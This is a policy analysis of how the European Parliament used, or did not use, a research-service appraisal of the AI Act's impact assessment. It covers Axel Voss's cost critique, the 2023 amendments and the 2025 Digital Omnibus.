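Parliament's research service cited Dalli's briefing several times between 2021 and 2024, mostly as further reading. None of these citations indicates that members changed the AI Act because of the briefing. Members may have used it without saying so, but showing that would require other evidence, such as an amendment whose author cited Dalli's findings as the reason for it.

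### Supply and citation

According to Anglmayer and colleagues, the Ex-Ante Impact Assessment Unit routinely sends its initial appraisals, without being asked, to the committee in charge of a proposal and the committees that give opinions on it. IMCO would therefore have received Dalli's briefing, though this doesn't show how many of its members read it.

The citations are easier to trace:

| Publication by the research service | Date | Reference to Dalli's briefing |
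|---|---|---|
| Briefing on the AI Act, first edition | November 2021 | Endnote and reading list |
| Digest of publications on AI | February 2022 | Entry with a short summary |
| Briefing on the AI Act, second edition | June 2023 | Endnote and reading list |
| Briefing on the AI Act, third edition | March 2024 | Endnote and reading list |
| Briefing on the AI Act, fourth edition | September 2024 | Endnote and reading list |
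| Web page on the progress of the AI Act | December 2024 | Not in the further reading |
| Briefing on the proposal to amend the AI Act | March 2026 | Not in the reading list |

In the November 2021 briefing *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Madiega cited the appraisal in an endnote to a sentence saying that the Commission had published an impact assessment, a supporting study and a draft law. Madiega then listed the Commission's six problems and four objectives without discussing how well it had argued for them. On costs, Madiega reported the Center for Data Innovation's figure of €31 billion and CEPS's objections to it, but not Dalli's view. A member who read only this briefing would have learned that the appraisal existed, but not what Dalli had concluded.

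The later editions of *Artificial Intelligence Act* add little. In the second, the European Parliamentary Research Service referred readers to Dalli "for an overview", and it repeated those words in the third and in the fourth, which Parliament published after the Act had become law.

The references to the appraisal stop after that. On Parliament's web page about the file, Madiega (2024) recommended six of the research service's publications. The list includes the June 2023 briefing that cites Dalli's briefing, but not Dalli's briefing itself. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) discusses the cost estimates in the impact assessment that Dalli had appraised, but its reading list does not include the appraisal.

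Research staff wrote all these publications, while members did their legislative work in other documents. IMCO and LIBE adopted a joint report by the rapporteurs Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, which the *Artificial Intelligence Act* page summarises. Other committees gave opinions, including the *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). It is unconfirmed whether the report, the opinions or the committee debates refer to Dalli's briefing. If they don't, that would be weak evidence that members ignored it, because members do not have to name a source when they propose an amendment.

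### Axel Voss's request for a new assessment

In March 2022 Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, posted a two-page document on his website titled *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*. In it he asked the IMCO and LIBE coordinators, the members who speak for each political group in a committee, to commission a substitute impact assessment from Dalli's unit. A substitute assessment was a much bigger job than an initial appraisal. Voss wanted the unit to concentrate on the share of AI that would count as high-risk and the cost of compliance.

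#### The share of high-risk AI

Voss wrote that, according to the impact assessment, only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The figure came from the supporting study, not the Commission, and referred to spending on AI. But Voss had good reason to question it. He quoted the passage in which Renda and colleagues admitted that the figure was uncertain and added that firms would adjust their investments in response to the law.

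His alternative was 35%, which he got by adding up the gross value added of the sectors that the high-risk rules covered. Gross value added is the value of what a sector produces minus the value of the goods and services it uses up in production. The 35% is therefore those sectors' share of the economy, not a share of AI systems. A university that uses AI to grade exams, schedule lectures and filter spam belongs entirely to a covered sector, but only the exam-grading system would probably count as high-risk.

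The two percentages may be compatible. If AI spending is spread evenly across the economy and a quarter of the spending in the covered sectors goes on high-risk uses, the high-risk share would be about 9%. It would reach 35% only if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk. At a 35% share, the study's higher estimate of the total cost for 2025 would rise from €726 million to about €2.5 billion.

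Voss also confused the definition of AI with the definition of high-risk AI. He objected that Article 3(1) and Annex I defined high-risk AI so broadly that it could include basic software tools, but those provisions defined AI in general. Article 6 and Annex III determined which systems were high-risk. Industry groups also worried that the general definition was too broad, but a simple sorting program would have had to meet the high-risk requirements only if it was also part of a regulated product or had a listed use.

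He asked whether legislators should cut the number of high-risk areas if the true share proved to be above 10%. The Commission had not compared alternative lists, but a substitute assessment could have estimated the costs and benefits of a shorter list and a longer list.

#### Wages and the cost to SMEs

Voss called the study's single hourly wage of €32 a radical simplification and correctly pointed out that industry had objected to it at the preparatory workshops. He was also right that AI developers and compliance staff often earn far more. But even a 50% higher wage would increase the total cost far less than raising the high-risk share from 10% to 35%.

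Voss put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €400,000 or more for an SME, but gave no source. The study's range for this was €80,000 to €160,000, and its maximum for all one-off costs was €330,050. Adding about €71,000 for a year's audit and the salary of someone to run the system would bring that maximum to roughly €400,000, which may be how he reached his figure. If so, he presented an upper limit as a minimum and included yearly costs in what he described as a one-off cost.

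He then calculated that the cost would reduce an average SME's profits by 40%. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, which gives a profit of €1 million. The arithmetic is correct for a single year. Over five years, however, €400,000 would be 8% of the firm's profits, and the study's €80,000 to €160,000 would be 1.6% to 3.2%.

However, the firm in Voss's example is large for an SME. Its turnover of €10 million is the EU's upper limit for a "small" enterprise, and most SMEs are well below it. For a start-up with a profit of €100,000, even the study's lower figures could amount to most or all of a year's earnings. The calculation exaggerates the burden on the firm Voss described, but his concern about new and very small firms was reasonable. It would apply only to those that provide high-risk systems and do not already have a quality management system.

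Voss also asked for the cost of external legal advice, staff time and lost investment. The study's estimate left out legal advice but already included staff time. On lost investment, he quoted the study's warning that one-off costs might deter new firms. The Commission had not estimated what this would cost the economy.

He compared the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law. He argued that, in its impact assessment for the GDPR, the Commission had calculated what firms would save from one set of rules but not what they would spend to comply. For the AI Act, it had at least estimated the cost of compliance, though he thought the estimate was too low.

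#### What the Board had said

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinions don't support Voss's claim that it "initially rejected" the AI Act because it predicted high compliance costs, especially for SMEs and start-ups. The Board's negative opinion was on a draft of the impact assessment, not on the Act. It found the draft unclear about the costs and asked the Commission to analyse "the effects of high costs", but made no forecast of its own. Voss did not mention that the Board's second opinion was positive. That opinion repeated that the costs were uncertain, which would have helped his case more than the prediction he attributed to the Board.

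#### The missing reference to Dalli

Voss cited the supporting study and referred to the Board, but he did not mention Dalli's briefing, which the same unit had published eight months earlier. He may still have read it. The unit hopes its initial appraisals will lead committees to ask for further work, and Voss was seeking some, but nothing in his request shows that the briefing prompted it. The coordinators' decision on the request is unconfirmed.

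### The amendments of June 2023

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Four of the changes described by the European Parliamentary Research Service concern matters that the Commission's impact assessment had covered thinly or not at all:

- Parliament extended the bans, for example to predictive policing based on profiling and to emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
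- It narrowed the high-risk category by requiring that a system in a listed area also pose a "significant risk".
- It required organisations that deploy a high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.
- It set rules for foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many different tasks.

Under Parliament's amendment, a hospital or an employer would carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, examining how one AI system might affect people's rights. Despite its name, this assessment has little in common with the report that Dalli appraised.

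Dalli may have criticised the Commission on some of these points, but his findings are not available for comparison. Even a match would not prove influence, because campaigners and political groups were also asking for the same changes. By November 2021, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the digital rights group Access Now wanted stronger requirements for impact assessments. Another non-profit, AlgorithmWatch, wanted every operator to assess the risks of its system case by case. Members discussed some 3,000 amendments at a committee debate on 30 June 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that the Socialists and Democrats and several other groups wanted a fundamental rights assessment before anyone used a high-risk system. Benifei called it a crucial point that was missing from the Commission's proposal.

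Dalli's briefing is an even less likely source for the rules on foundation models. The research service linked the debate about them to the recent and rapid development of general-purpose AI. It gave ChatGPT as its example of a generative model, which OpenAI released 16 months after Dalli wrote. Businesses had asked a related question in 2021, about who would be responsible if a customer used a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose. The Council had included general-purpose AI in its position in December 2022, six months before Parliament voted.

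It is unconfirmed whether a committee asked the unit to assess the costs and benefits of these amendments. The Commission's 2021 estimates could not have replaced such an assessment. The only recurring cost they included for users of high-risk AI was human oversight, so a fundamental rights assessment would have been an additional expense. The "significant risk" test, by contrast, would have lowered total costs by reducing the number of systems that had to meet the requirements. Without new estimates, members could not tell whether their version of the law would cost more or less than the Commission's.

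Some of these changes became law. According to the March 2024 edition of *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the final text includes a significant-risk test at Parliament's request, though systems that profile people always count as high-risk. The text also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment in some cases. There is no documented link between these changes and the appraisal.

### The AI Liability Directive

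Parliament made fuller use of the unit on a related proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission put forward in 2022 to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion on the draft impact assessment, *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was positive with reservations. Parliament's legal affairs committee later obtained a complementary impact assessment, dated September 2024, which added to the Commission's analysis.

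This was close to what Voss had wanted for the AI Act, and it shows that a committee could obtain new analysis well after the Commission had published a proposal. It is also a clearer example of active use, because a committee receives an initial appraisal automatically but commissions an assessment only when it has decided that the existing one is not enough.

### The 2025–2026 amendment of the AI Act

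On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the AI Act. Among other changes, it would postpone the high-risk rules, due to apply from 2 August 2026, until technical standards or other compliance tools were ready. The rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical. Niestadt pointed out that the Commission's own guidance requires one when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there is a choice between policy options. Parliament had also urged the Commission that September to prepare impact assessments for all legislative proposals. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that the changes went far beyond "targeted modification".

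The case for an assessment seems strong, because there was a real choice about the delay and the sums were large. The Commission wanted to link the deadlines to the availability of standards, while the Council and Parliament's two lead committees preferred fixed dates. Telecoms companies wanted a longer delay, and NGOs opposed changing the timetable. The Commission estimated that the amendments could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, near the top of the €100 million to €500 million range it gave in 2021 for EU-wide compliance costs in 2025.

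More than half of the saving, €222.75 million, would come from relaxing a duty on firms to ensure that their staff understand AI. The Commission and its consultants had not included this duty among the five requirements they priced in 2021, so the original estimates left out the largest cost that the Commission now proposed to remove. In a working document published with the amendment, the Commission also acknowledged that several of its original estimates of compliance costs might have been too low. This supports part of Voss's complaint, though not his particular figures.

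Without a new impact assessment, the unit could not write an initial appraisal like Dalli's. It could still analyse the working document or, at a committee's request, produce its own assessment. Niestadt works for a different part of the research service, the Members' Research Service. Niestadt's briefing summarises the proposal and the reactions to it.

The Commission did prepare an impact assessment for its revision of the Cybersecurity Act, and the research service appraised it. According to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*, the appraisal found that the Commission had defined the problem well and made a good case for revising the law, but that the assessment lacked operational objectives, meaning concrete targets for what the measures should deliver.
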